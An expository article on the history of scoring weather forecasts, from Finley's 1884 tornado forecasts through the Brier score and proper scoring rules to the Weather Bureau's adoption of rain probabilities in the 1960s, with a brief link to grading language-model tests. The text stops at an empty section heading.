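# How forecasting institutions came to reward calibrated uncertainty, and what AI evaluation can borrow

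## Why counting correct forecasts misleads, and how probabilities are scored

Forecast verification is the routine comparison of forecasts with what happened. Weather services in the United States and western Europe began regular forecasting between 1850 and 1870, and disputes soon followed over how good the forecasts were. The methods that meteorologists and statisticians developed in those disputes apply to any statement about something uncertain, such as an economist's projection, an intelligence estimate or an AI model's answer to a factual question. A categorical forecast names one outcome and gives no probability, as in "rain tomorrow". A probability forecast gives the chance of a defined event, as in "30 percent chance of rain". The obvious way to measure the quality of categorical forecasts is to calculate the share that came true. An American experiment with tornado forecasts showed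 in 1884 that this measure can be badly misleading.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather stations, made the forecasts in March, April and May of that year. He divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. Twice a day he stated for each district whether conditions were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He then treated "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado, and counted it correct only if a funnel cloud appeared inside the district within the period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pooled the results:

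| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert of the US Geological Survey replied that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. Someone signing only as "G" wrote in *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95 percent. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that Gilbert wrote this letter too, though nobody has confirmed it.

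Finley's tornado warnings lowered his percent correct. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true. If he had said "no tornado" each time, he would have been right 72 times, and his total of correct forecasts would have risen from 2,708 to 2,752. Percent correct always favors naming the more likely outcome. Because a tornado is almost never likely in one district within eight hours, a forecaster whose career depended on percent correct would have done best to stop issuing warnings.

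Yet Finley clearly knew something about tornadoes. They followed 28 percent of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9 percent of his other forecasts, so a district he marked as favorable for tornadoes was about 33 times as likely to have one as a district he didn't. Percent correct hides this because most of the score comes from 2,680 easy cases in which he correctly forecast no tornado.

Gilbert left out the easy cases and counted only the occasions when Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. There were 100 + 51 − 28 = 123 of these, and Finley was right on 28, a ratio of 0.228. Gilbert then allowed for luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 warnings scattered at random would have hit about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them. Subtracting these lucky hits from the numerator and denominator gives Finley a score of (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216, while someone who never forecasts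 a tornado now scores zero.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a different method in the same year. He imagined that an infallible witness answers a fraction *i* of the questions and an ignorant witness answers the rest at random, and asked what value of *i* would reproduce Finley's table. The ignorant witness says "tornado" equally often whether or not one is coming, so subtracting the rate of tornado forecasts on quiet occasions from the rate on tornado occasions cancels that witness's share and leaves *i*. For Finley, that is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Forecasters who always or never predict a tornado score zero.

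Both corrections indicate that Finley had skill, but they give very different amounts, mainly because of how they treat his 72 false alarms. Gilbert counted them alongside the 51 tornadoes, so they lower his score substantially. Peirce divided them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely affect his. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, notes that when an event is this rare, Peirce's index is close to the share of tornadoes that were correctly forecast. Which score is better depends on how much a false alarm matters, which can't be determined from the table.

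Some contemporaries doubted the whole effort to score forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected percent correct for chance, got 0.355, and remarked that the correction "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". In Germany, Köppen held that no single number could express a forecast's value, and preferred to print the full table. H. A. Hazen objected to the district boundaries in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, noting that a tornado five miles outside the forecast district counted against the forecaster twice, as a false alarm and as a miss. For June 1885, Gilbert's simpler ratio gave Finley 15 percent, while Hazen gave partial credit for near misses and arrived at 49 percent. Hazen had taken up the question at Finley's request and called his weights a working hypothesis, so the 49 percent deserves little trust, but his objection to the boundaries is sound.

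### Calibration and resolution

Finley's problem was partly the form of his forecasts. When he forecast "favorable", a tornado occurred about 28 percent of the time, but he scored the forecast as though it meant "tornado". Brown (2002) observes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that a categorical forecast amounts to a probability forecast that uses only 0 and 1. A forecaster who can use the numbers in between can report a raised risk without claiming that the event will happen.

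The drawback of this freedom is that a single probability forecast can no longer be simply right or wrong. If it rains after a forecast of 10 percent, the forecaster has not made a mistake, because rain should follow one in ten such forecasts. Doswell and Brooks, in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer for weather forecasters, conclude that only a collection of forecasts can be judged. Two properties of the collection matter most.

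Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains 20 percent of the time. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. A forecaster who always states the event's overall frequency, or base rate, has no resolution. Doswell and Brooks call the base rate a "know-nothing" forecast.

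*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the difference with two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day, while the other gives 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the 50 percent days, all of the 100 percent days and none of the 0 percent days. But only the second forecaster helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

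Calibration is an even weaker sign of expertise than the example suggests, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration, whatever the weather does, with a randomized procedure that uses no meteorology. Calibration alone therefore cannot separate real expertise from an uninformative procedure, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out.

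Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. If rain fell on only 40 percent of the days for which a forecaster said 70 percent, a user can read each 70 as 40 without losing information. Foster and Hart proved that this works in real time as well as in hindsight. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the average squared error, in the long run, by at least the forecaster's calibration error. Such relabeling cannot add resolution, as Zhu and Ebert stress in their notes on verification, because it cannot separate days that the forecaster gave the same probability.

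Calibration still matters because most users take a stated probability at face value. A person who cancels an event because of a "70 percent" forecast has been misled if such forecasts come true only 40 percent of the time. Forecasts therefore need a score that responds to both properties.

### The Brier score and its parts

The usual choice comes from Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, whose colleagues had been trying it on experimental rain forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

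B = (1/N) × the sum of (p − x)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, *x* is the outcome and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The original version in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its scores for yes-or-no events are twice the modern ones and range from 0 to 2.

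In 1973 Murphy, the later historian of the Finley affair, split the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let group *k* hold n_k forecasts of probability P_k, let f_k be the share of them on which the event happened, and let *b* be the base rate. Then:

- Reliability is the sum over groups of (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)². It measures miscalibration, so zero is best.
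- Resolution is the sum over groups of (n_k/N)(f_k − b)². Larger is better.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends only on the weather and is the same for every forecaster.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's. It uses three scores: one for the forecasts as issued, one after replacing the forecasts in each group with that group's observed frequency, and one after replacing every forecast with the base rate. Reliability is the improvement from the first score to the second, resolution is the improvement from the third to the second, and uncertainty is the third score itself. When resolution is subtracted from reliability and uncertainty is added, the second and third scores cancel, leaving the score of the forecasts as issued.

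For alternating rain, Foster and Hart also consider someone who sorts the days perfectly but too timidly, with 75 percent before wet days and 25 percent before dry ones. The parts then come out as follows:

| Forecast before wet / dry days | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

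The timid forecaster is badly calibrated and still far better than the perfectly calibrated one who says 50 percent every day.

Real forecasters more often err in the other direction. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier printed, it rained only half the time when the forecast probability was 80 to 100 percent. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecasts had some resolution, but the probabilities needed adjusting.

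Finley's forecasts have the same defect in an extreme form. Read as probabilities of 1 and 0, they have a Brier score equal to his share of errors, 95/2,803 = 0.0339. Always stating the base rate of 1.8 percent would have scored 0.0179, about half as much. Replacing "tornado" with 28 percent and "no tornado" with 0.9 percent lowers his score to 0.0153, which is better than the base rate. His resolution was therefore 0.0179 − 0.0153, or about 0.0025 before rounding, and his reliability term was 0.0186. Nearly all of the reliability term came from treating a 28 percent risk as a certainty. The relabeled score overstates his skill a little, since nobody could have known the 28 percent in advance.

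These figures are hard to read on their own, because for a rare event every sensible score is tiny. A skill score makes them readable by expressing the improvement over a simple reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − B/B_ref

Perfect forecasts have a skill score of 1, and the reference forecast has a skill score of 0. Brier's paper gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Their Brier score in its modern form was 0.095, and stating 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21, so their skill was 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55. Measured against the base rate, Finley's forecasts have a skill of −0.90 as he scored them and 0.142 after relabeling. Doolittle had also reached 0.142 in 1885, using a measure that Murphy identifies as the squared correlation between forecast and outcome. The results match because the two formulas are the same for relabeled yes-or-no forecasts.

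A skill score is only as informative as the reference forecast it uses. Siegert warns that the base rate is often too easy to beat where the weather has a trend or tends to persist. He tested forecasts of European summer temperature made up to three months ahead, using a version of the Brier score for continuous quantities. When he changed the reference from the long-run distribution of temperatures to a simple forecast based on the previous summer, the measured resolution of the same forecasts fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees.

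The Brier score also has no single value that indicates ignorance. Always stating 50 percent for Finley's tornadoes would score 0.25, and always stating 1.8 percent would score 0.0179, although neither policy distinguishes one day from another. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no score that averages over individual forecasts can both treat all such constant forecasts alike and encourage honest probabilities. They judged honesty more important, and most of the field agrees in practice.

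### Why squared error makes honesty the best policy

Brier worried more about how scoring would change forecasters' behavior than about the measurement itself. He wrote that a forecaster may resort to "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Hedging here means stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, to get a better score or avoid blame. According to Murphy, this danger apparently never came up in the arguments over Finley, even though scoring by percent correct gave Finley a strong incentive to stop forecasting tornadoes.

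A proper scoring rule is a score on which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is one, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* and states *p*. With probability *q* it rains and the squared error is (1 − p)²; otherwise the error is p². The expected error is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

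The forecaster controls only the first term of the last line, which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. The other term, q(1 − q), is the expected penalty that an honest forecaster still receives because the outcome is uncertain.

Squaring the error looks like a technical detail, and a newcomer might prefer the plain distance between forecast and outcome. With that absolute error, the expected penalty becomes:

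q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point lies at one end. The line slopes upward if *q* is below one half, making 0 the best probability to state, and downward if *q* is above one half, making 1 the best. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying so, but only 0.30 from saying 0. Squared error reverses the ranking, with an expected error of 0.21 for saying 30 percent and 0.30 for saying 0. Absolute error therefore rewards probability forecasters for making categorical forecasts, with the same bias toward the likelier outcome that percent correct has.

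The logarithmic score, which Jolliffe and Stephenson also discuss, is another proper scoring rule. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty far more severely than the Brier score does. A forecaster who states a probability of 0 for an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty, while the worst possible Brier score for a single forecast is 1.

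Small changes to a proper score can make it improper. A skill score stays proper if it divides by a reference fixed in advance. If the reference is instead the base rate of the forecasts being scored, the outcomes enter the formula twice, and Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score is then proper only in the limit of a large sample. An organization that ranks people on a few dozen forecasts each should therefore take its base rate from earlier records.

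Another limit of proper scoring rules is that an honest forecaster can still be badly calibrated. The rules remove a motive for misreporting, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Forecasters still need records of their past forecasts to learn, for example, that events they call 90 percent likely happen only half the time.

### When to answer and when to abstain

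Many tests do not ask for a probability. They ask for an answer, and allow at most the alternative of abstention, such as leaving a question blank or saying "I don't know". The same reasoning about expected scores applies. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the error penalty. A person who has a chance *c* of being right expects this from answering:

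c − L(1 − c)

Answering beats abstaining when that quantity is above zero, which means c(1 + L) > L, or:

c > L/(1 + L)

The table applies the rule to four penalties and adds what a person who is 60 percent sure would expect to gain by answering.

| Error penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected points at 60% sure | Best choice at 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | Answer |
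| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. This is the same as scoring by percent correct, which is how most tests of language models are graded, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A test designer who wants answers only above some confidence *t* can set the penalty for a wrong answer, L, to t/(1 − t). For 80 percent confidence, the penalty is 4.

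The rule also applies to warnings, if a warning counts as an answer and silence as abstention. According to Murphy, a writer called Nichols argued in 1890 that the more a community gains from a warning that comes true, the lower the probability needed to justify issuing it.

Finley's "favorable" districts had a 28 percent chance of a tornado. By the formula, warning them was worthwhile for anyone whose loss from a false alarm was less than about 0.39 times their gain from a successful warning. Percent correct counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equal errors, so a warning improves the score only when the chance of a tornado is above 50 percent. None of Finley's warnings met that threshold.

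An error penalty works only as well as people judge their own chances. Someone who feels 90 percent sure but is right 60 percent of the time will answer at L = 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The penalty also gives less information than a stated probability. At L = 3, a person who is 76 percent sure and a person who is 99 percent sure both answer, and each earns one point if right. If they had stated their confidence, the Brier score would have penalized the first by 0.058 and the second by 0.0001.

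## How the US Weather Bureau began forecasting the chance of rain

Some forecasters stated probabilities long before there was an agreed way to score them. In *The early history of probability forecasts* (1998), Murphy found that odds and probabilities appeared in a few weather forecasts more than 200 years ago. But the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, did not begin a nationwide program of rain probability forecasts until 1965.

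### Confidence weights and percentages

In 1906 W. E. Cooke, who forecast the weather in Western Australia, suggested attaching a number from 1 to 5 to each forecast to show how reliable it was. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, a 5 meant almost absolute certainty, a 4 meant that the forecast might be wrong about once in ten times, and a 3 meant that it would probably be wrong about four times in ten. The two lowest numbers were defined only in words, such as "the barest possibility", so they could not be checked against a record of his forecasts as the 3s and 4s could.

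By 1920, Cleve Hallenbeck was issuing rain probabilities as percentages for the Pecos Valley from the Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, according to Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks thinks Hallenbeck may have been the first to describe recognizably modern probability forecasts, because he tied a number to a clearly defined event.

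Glenn Brier took up the idea inside the Bureau in 1944, six years before he published his score. He argued that probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and easier to verify. In a passage quoted in Lyons's blog post on his work, Brier wrote that the forecaster's duty "ends with providing accurate and unbiased estimates of the probabilities", leaving users to decide what to do about the weather.

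Several small trials followed. Forecasters at Salt Lake City attached confidence factors to their rain and temperature forecasts in the winter of 1949–50, with good results. After four winters of forecasts at San Francisco, Halbert Root concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful rain probabilities up to two days ahead. A few services also began giving rain probabilities to the public. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) lists the Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster in Hartford, Connecticut, from 1955, and the Bureau's offices in Los Angeles from 1956 and San Francisco from 1957.

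### Why one yes-or-no forecast cannot suit everyone

The main argument for probabilities concerned the people who use forecasts. Suppose that someone can pay C to protect against rain, and will lose V if it rains and they have not paid. Protection costs C whatever the weather does. If the probability of rain is *p*, going without protection costs pV on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when:

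C < pV, or p > C/V

Two American meteorologists, J. C. Thompson and Irving Gringorten, each published a version of this rule in 1950. Wilks notes that Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham had derived something similar for categorical forecasts in 1922. But Ångström's early papers on the subject remained largely unknown until shortly before Liljas and Murphy described them in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (1994). The rule is a precise form of the point Nichols made about warnings in 1890. The threshold C/V depends on the user's costs, which the forecaster usually doesn't know.

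For example, a builder who can pay $100 to protect fresh concrete that would cost $1,000 to replace should do so whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent. An outdoor event organizer who can pay $600 for a tent to avoid losing $1,000 should do so only when the chance is above 60 percent. On a day with a 30 percent chance of rain, the builder should pay and the organizer should not, so a forecast of just "rain" or "no rain" would lead one of them to the wrong decision.

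The cost of ignoring this difference shows up over many days. Wilks gives a hypothetical set of perfectly calibrated forecasts, ranging from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, for a place where it rains 30 percent of the time. Applied to the builder and the organizer, they produce these average daily expenses, counting both protection and losses:

| What the user relies on | Builder | Organizer |
|---|---|---|
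| Probability forecasts | $71 | $262 |
| "Rain" whenever the chance is 50 percent or more | $118 | $268 |
| "Rain" whenever the chance is 30 percent or more | $81 | $306 |
| No forecast, only the base rate | $100 (always protect) | $300 (never protect) |

With a cutoff of 50 percent, the forecaster says "rain" on 30 percent of days, so the builder spends an average of $30 a day on protection. Rain also follows a "no rain" forecast on 8.8 percent of days, which adds $88 and brings the builder's average to $118. Protecting the concrete every day would cost less than following these forecasts. Lowering the cutoff to 30 percent helps the builder but leaves the organizer worse off than if they never rented a tent.

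A forecaster who chooses a cutoff makes part of the user's decision without knowing what is at stake. Probabilities leave that decision to the user, and Wilks reports that they keep their advantage in much more complicated decisions. The simple rule assumes that protection works completely, that the user cares only about average expense, and that one day's decision doesn't affect the next. The last assumption fails for a builder who has to pour ruined concrete again. Very poor probabilities can also lose their advantage, and people still disagreed about whether forecasters could produce good ones.

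### Why adoption took so long

Some of the resistance came from the forecasters. Stallard, who worked at the Bureau's Philadelphia station, wrote that they too often forecast plain "rain" or "no rain" in order "to avoid criticism", even when they could not do so accurately. Presumably a hedged forecast looked evasive. The usual hedges were also vague. Some forecasters used "chance" for a probability of 50 percent, and others for one below 20 percent.

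Writing down probabilities also showed forecasters how little they knew. When the Bureau's short-range forecasting group tried the new score around 1950, the score drew some criticism. Brier attributed most of this to misunderstanding, or to forecasters' disillusionment at how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

Producing the probabilities was also a practical problem. Researchers had built statistical aids from local weather records, but according to Stallard almost all worked only for certain seasons or for part of the forecast period, and computer time was expensive. Forecasters would have to rely on their own judgment for most probabilities. Users had little reason to trust such numbers without a long record of results, and few offices could build one because few issued probabilities.

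In 1966, Edward Epstein, a meteorologist who favored probability forecasts, wrote that he thought the evidence for their usefulness was so clear that the Bureau would have adopted them much sooner if not for doubts, "especially on the part of the meteorologists", about how to use and interpret them. Epstein had doubts too. Wilks explains that, before seeing any results, Epstein gave a forecaster's stated probability about as much weight as ten past cases. If a forecaster said 50 percent, Epstein thought the true chance could easily be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

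Epstein also showed how a record could reduce this doubt. If a forecaster has stated a probability *s* on *n* occasions and it rained on *r* of them, his revised estimate of the chance of rain is:

(10s + r)/(10 + n)

Epstein's estimate starts close to the forecaster's own number and moves toward the observed frequency as cases accumulate. In an experiment at Philadelphia, forecasters gave a 50 percent chance of rain 23 times, and it rained on 12 of those occasions. The estimate becomes (5 + 12)/(10 + 23), or 52 percent, and its standard deviation falls from 15 percentage points to 9.

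### The Philadelphia experiment

That experiment ran from February 1963 to January 1965 at the Bureau's airport station. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty gave a probability of measurable rain or snow at Philadelphia International Airport, usually for each of the next few 12-hour periods. Forecasters mostly used steps of 10 percent, with finer steps near the extremes, and relied on their own judgment. Stallard compared the forecasts with the outcomes. For the period 12 to 24 hours after the weather map that the forecasters worked from, the results were as follows:

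| Stated probability | Forecasts | Followed by rain or snow | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| Under 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| All | 1,462 | 262 | 18% |

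The half-forecasts arise because Stallard split forecasts of 15 and 25 percent equally between the neighboring rows. From 10 to 80 percent, the observed frequency was within 3 points of the stated probability. The forecasters slightly overstated the chance of rain at the top of the scale. Their forecasts also had considerable resolution. More than half were below 10 percent, and rain or snow followed only 22 of those 781.

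To measure skill, Stallard compared the forecasts' Brier scores with those from always stating 22.5 percent, the average frequency over the previous 20 years, which meteorologists call climatology. He reported that the forecasts improved on climatology by 41 percent at 12 to 24 hours, 33 percent at 24 to 36 hours and only 5 percent at 36 to 48 hours.

The decline is real, but his method distorts its size. Stallard calculated the percentage improvement separately for each stated probability, then averaged those percentages according to the number of forecasts. At 36 to 48 hours, the forecasters said 90 percent only once, and it stayed dry. That single forecast counted as an improvement of −1,925 percent, which took 2.6 points off the average for all 731 forecasts. The usual skill score compares total squared errors instead, and applying it to Stallard's tables gives a steadier decline:

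| Period after map time | Forecasts | Improvement Stallard reported | Improvement from total squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 24 hours | 1,462 | 41% | about 40% |
| 24 to 36 hours | 1,462 | 33% | about 24% |
| 36 to 48 hours | 731 | 5% | about 11% |

On either calculation, most of the skill had disappeared by the second day. Calibration also weakened. At 36 to 48 hours, rain or snow followed only 5 of the 16 forecasts of 50 percent. Stallard concluded that subjective probabilities in steps of 10 percent were reliable up to 36 hours ahead, but that beyond that the average forecaster could not estimate probabilities between 40 and 100 percent to within 10 points. He suggested capping public forecasts for the second day at 80 percent.

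He also objected to judging a forecast for several hundred square miles by a single rain gauge. For five months he compared forecasts with observations from ten stations between Baltimore and Newark, and the measured improvement over climatology at 12 to 24 hours rose from 40 to 55 percent. He had changed the definition of rain at the same time, so the extra gauges can't account for all of the gain.

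### The trial of 1965–66

On June 10, 1965, George Cressman, the Bureau's director of national meteorological services, wrote to all the regional directors about making forecasts more accurate and more useful. He admitted that nobody knew how small forecast errors could become, or what level of error the public would accept. In the meantime, he wanted forecasters to tell people how uncertain a forecast was. Verification statistics were too hard for most people to use, so he thought the most practical way to do this was "through the language of probability". He wanted the public to learn what the numbers meant before large-scale use began, and he wanted some forecasters to get brief training. He enclosed a plan for the regions to adapt.

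In the plan's first stage, the Weather Bureau tested the forecasts without releasing them to the public. According to Diemer's *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (1966), the Western Region, based in Salt Lake City, ran the trial from October 1965 to March 1966. Six forecast centers and 26 local stations took part, following rules that covered every step from the definition of rain to the return of the scores.

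Precipitation counted as having occurred if at least 0.01 inch fell at the official rain gauge during the forecast period. The probability therefore applied to one point, and Cressman expected that with it, forecasters would no longer need to say how much of an area would get rain.

The choice of a point matters most for showers. Epstein worked out the difference in 1966 for an idealized case with circular rain areas scattered at random. If each rain area is Q times the size of the forecast area, then:

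1 − P_area = (1 − P_point)^k, where k = (1 + 1/√Q)²

Here P_point is the chance of rain at the gauge, and P_area is the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. Suppose P_point is 10 percent. If each shower covers a quarter of the forecast area, *k* is 9 and P_area is 61 percent. For a weather system 100 times larger than the forecast area, *k* is 1.21 and P_area is only 12 percent.

Forecasters had to choose a probability from 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent. Forecast centers could change the values below 10 percent at the start, but then had to keep the ones they chose. Because the list was fixed, forecasts fell into groups large enough to check for calibration.

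Four times a day, the forecast centers sent local stations a new guidance message, the FP-3, with probabilities for five periods over the next 72 hours. The local forecaster read them and then made a separate forecast for the same periods.

The local office entered the squared error for each forecast on a form. The regional office then calculated the percentage improvement over forecasts based on each station's long-term frequency of precipitation. Because these frequencies came from earlier records, the score stayed proper, meaning that forecasters could expect their best score by reporting the probability they believed.

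**Feedback.** Stations sent in their forms weekly, and the regional office returned the results every month.

In January the region added 16 more stations for a three-month exercise, most of them without guidance of their own. These stations graphed their calibration, and headquarters returned the graphs with comments. The instructions advised forecasters to get calibration right first and then work on resolution, by using high and low probabilities as often as calibration allowed. They also warned that forecasters had been considerably overstating the chance of rain at the higher probabilities.

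Diemer gives these average improvements over climatology for the six-month trial:

| Hours ahead | Forecast centers | Local stations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 36 | 14% | 21% |
| 36 to 72 | 3% | 6% |

As Diemer points out, these too are averages of percentages rather than comparisons of total error, so they give only a rough idea of overall skill. The local forecasters could also see the guidance, so their lead shows what they added to it, not how they would have done alone. Most could improve on the guidance for the first 24 hours, and a few could do so beyond 36 hours.

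Individual stations differed widely from these averages. San Francisco's forecasts beat climatology by a wide margin out to 72 hours. At Las Vegas, the guidance from Los Angeles beat climatology over the first 36 hours in only one of the six months, by 3 percent. The Las Vegas forecasters did better than the guidance every month, but beat climatology in only three. Some results improved over time. The Seattle center's guidance for Pendleton, Oregon, was worse than climatology from October to December, then 6, 10 and 19 percent better in January, February and March. Practice and monthly scores may have helped, but so may the change of season.

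Of the 14 stations that sent enough data from the three-month exercise, Diemer judged that nine had good calibration and five needed more training. He nonetheless concluded that nearly all stations had become proficient.

### When the public began to receive the forecasts

Histories usually date the national program to 1965, as Winkler and Murphy do. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) gives the same year for a program that routinely supplied the probabilities to the public. The Western Region's records support 1965 as the year the program started inside the Bureau, but they date regular public release in that region to a later year.

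The trial was as much a period of training as a test. On September 1, 1965, the regional director barred public release of the probabilities for six months, after which the Bureau would review the data and decide whether to continue and to issue them publicly. By December 30, halfway through, regional headquarters already expected most local forecasts to include probabilities once the training period ended, though it repeated that the practice forecasts were not for release.

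In *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967* (1967), Woodrow Dickey, at the same regional headquarters, described those 12 months as the first full year of probability forecasts issued to the public in the Western Region. Regular public release across the region therefore began in April 1966, although Los Angeles and San Francisco had issued such forecasts in the 1950s. Other regions may have followed a different timetable, since Cressman had asked each to develop its own program.

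In their first year, the public forecasts did well for the hours just ahead. Dickey scored the early-morning forecasts from 43 stations. Half the stations improved on climatology by at least 44 percent for "today", 18 percent for "tonight" and 8 percent for "tomorrow". No station did worse than climatology for the first two periods, but one in ten did for "tomorrow".

Canada's weather service followed much later, announcing probabilities of precipitation in public forecasts in 1982, according to *Probability of Precipitation (PoP) in Public Forecasts Announced* (2024), a page from the archives of the Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society.

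## How weather forecasters responded to what they were scored on

After the Weather Bureau began publishing rain probabilities, its offices scored forecasters by squared error, a measure on which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe. The public also judged the forecasts and could complain, but kept no such records. Television forecasters depended mainly on their audiences, so comparing them with Bureau forecasters gives some idea of how much the scoring mattered.

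### The 1972 survey

*Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a survey of forecasters about their own habits. In May 1972 the researchers mailed 1,015 questionnaires to offices of the National Weather Service, as the Bureau was by then called, and 689 came back. About half of the forecasters said that how they thought the public read the numbers affected their forecasts. Some shaded their forecasts toward certainty, and others shaded them toward climatology. A forecaster who believed the chance was 70 percent might say 80 in the first case and 60 in the second.

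Both are hedging, which the Brier score is supposed to discourage, but it only weakly penalizes forecasts that differ slightly from what the forecaster believes. For someone who believes the probability is 70 percent, saying 80 raises the expected squared error only from 0.21 to 0.22. A forecaster who dreaded angry phone calls might well accept that increase.

Forecasters also disagreed about what the probability of rain meant. The official definition was the average chance of measurable rain at a point in the forecast area, but according to Winkler and Murphy, only 40 percent of those surveyed preferred it. Another 36 percent preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 15 percent preferred the share of the area that would get wet. Some used these other definitions when preparing forecasts, even though the Service checked the results at a single rain gauge. Murphy and Winkler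 recommended a self-teaching manual on probability for all forecasters.

### Three meanings of a good forecast

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, later separated the issues that the survey had raised into consistency, quality and value. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster thinks. Quality is agreement between forecasts and the weather. Value is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions. In a passage that Brown quotes, Murphy calls the common practice of leaving out uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". By that standard, a forecaster who thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain but announces only "rain" has given an inconsistent forecast, even if it rains.

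A proper score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but honest forecasters can still misjudge the weather. It also doesn't account for what users stand to lose, so forecasts can become less valuable to them even as the Brier score improves.

Suppose a place has four equally common kinds of day, with a 2, 14, 50 or 90 percent chance of rain. Forecaster A can tell the two drier kinds apart but not the two wetter ones, and forecaster B has the opposite problem. Both are honest and perfectly calibrated. Their users are the builder and the organizer from the earlier example. The builder should pay for protection when the chance of rain is above 10 percent, and the organizer should when it is above 60 percent.

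| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the four kinds of day | 2%, 14%, 70%, 70% | 8%, 8%, 50%, 90% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| Builder's average daily expense | $80 | $90 |
| Organizer's average daily expense | $340 | $315 |

B has the better score and serves the organizer better. The builder should still prefer A, because B's 8 percent forecasts include days when the chance is 14 percent, and protecting the concrete is worthwhile on those days. Murphy warns that such reversals can occur when people reduce forecast quality to a single measure. He also shows that inconsistency harms more than the forecaster's integrity, because it affects both the quality and the value of forecasts.

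### How well calibrated the forecasters were

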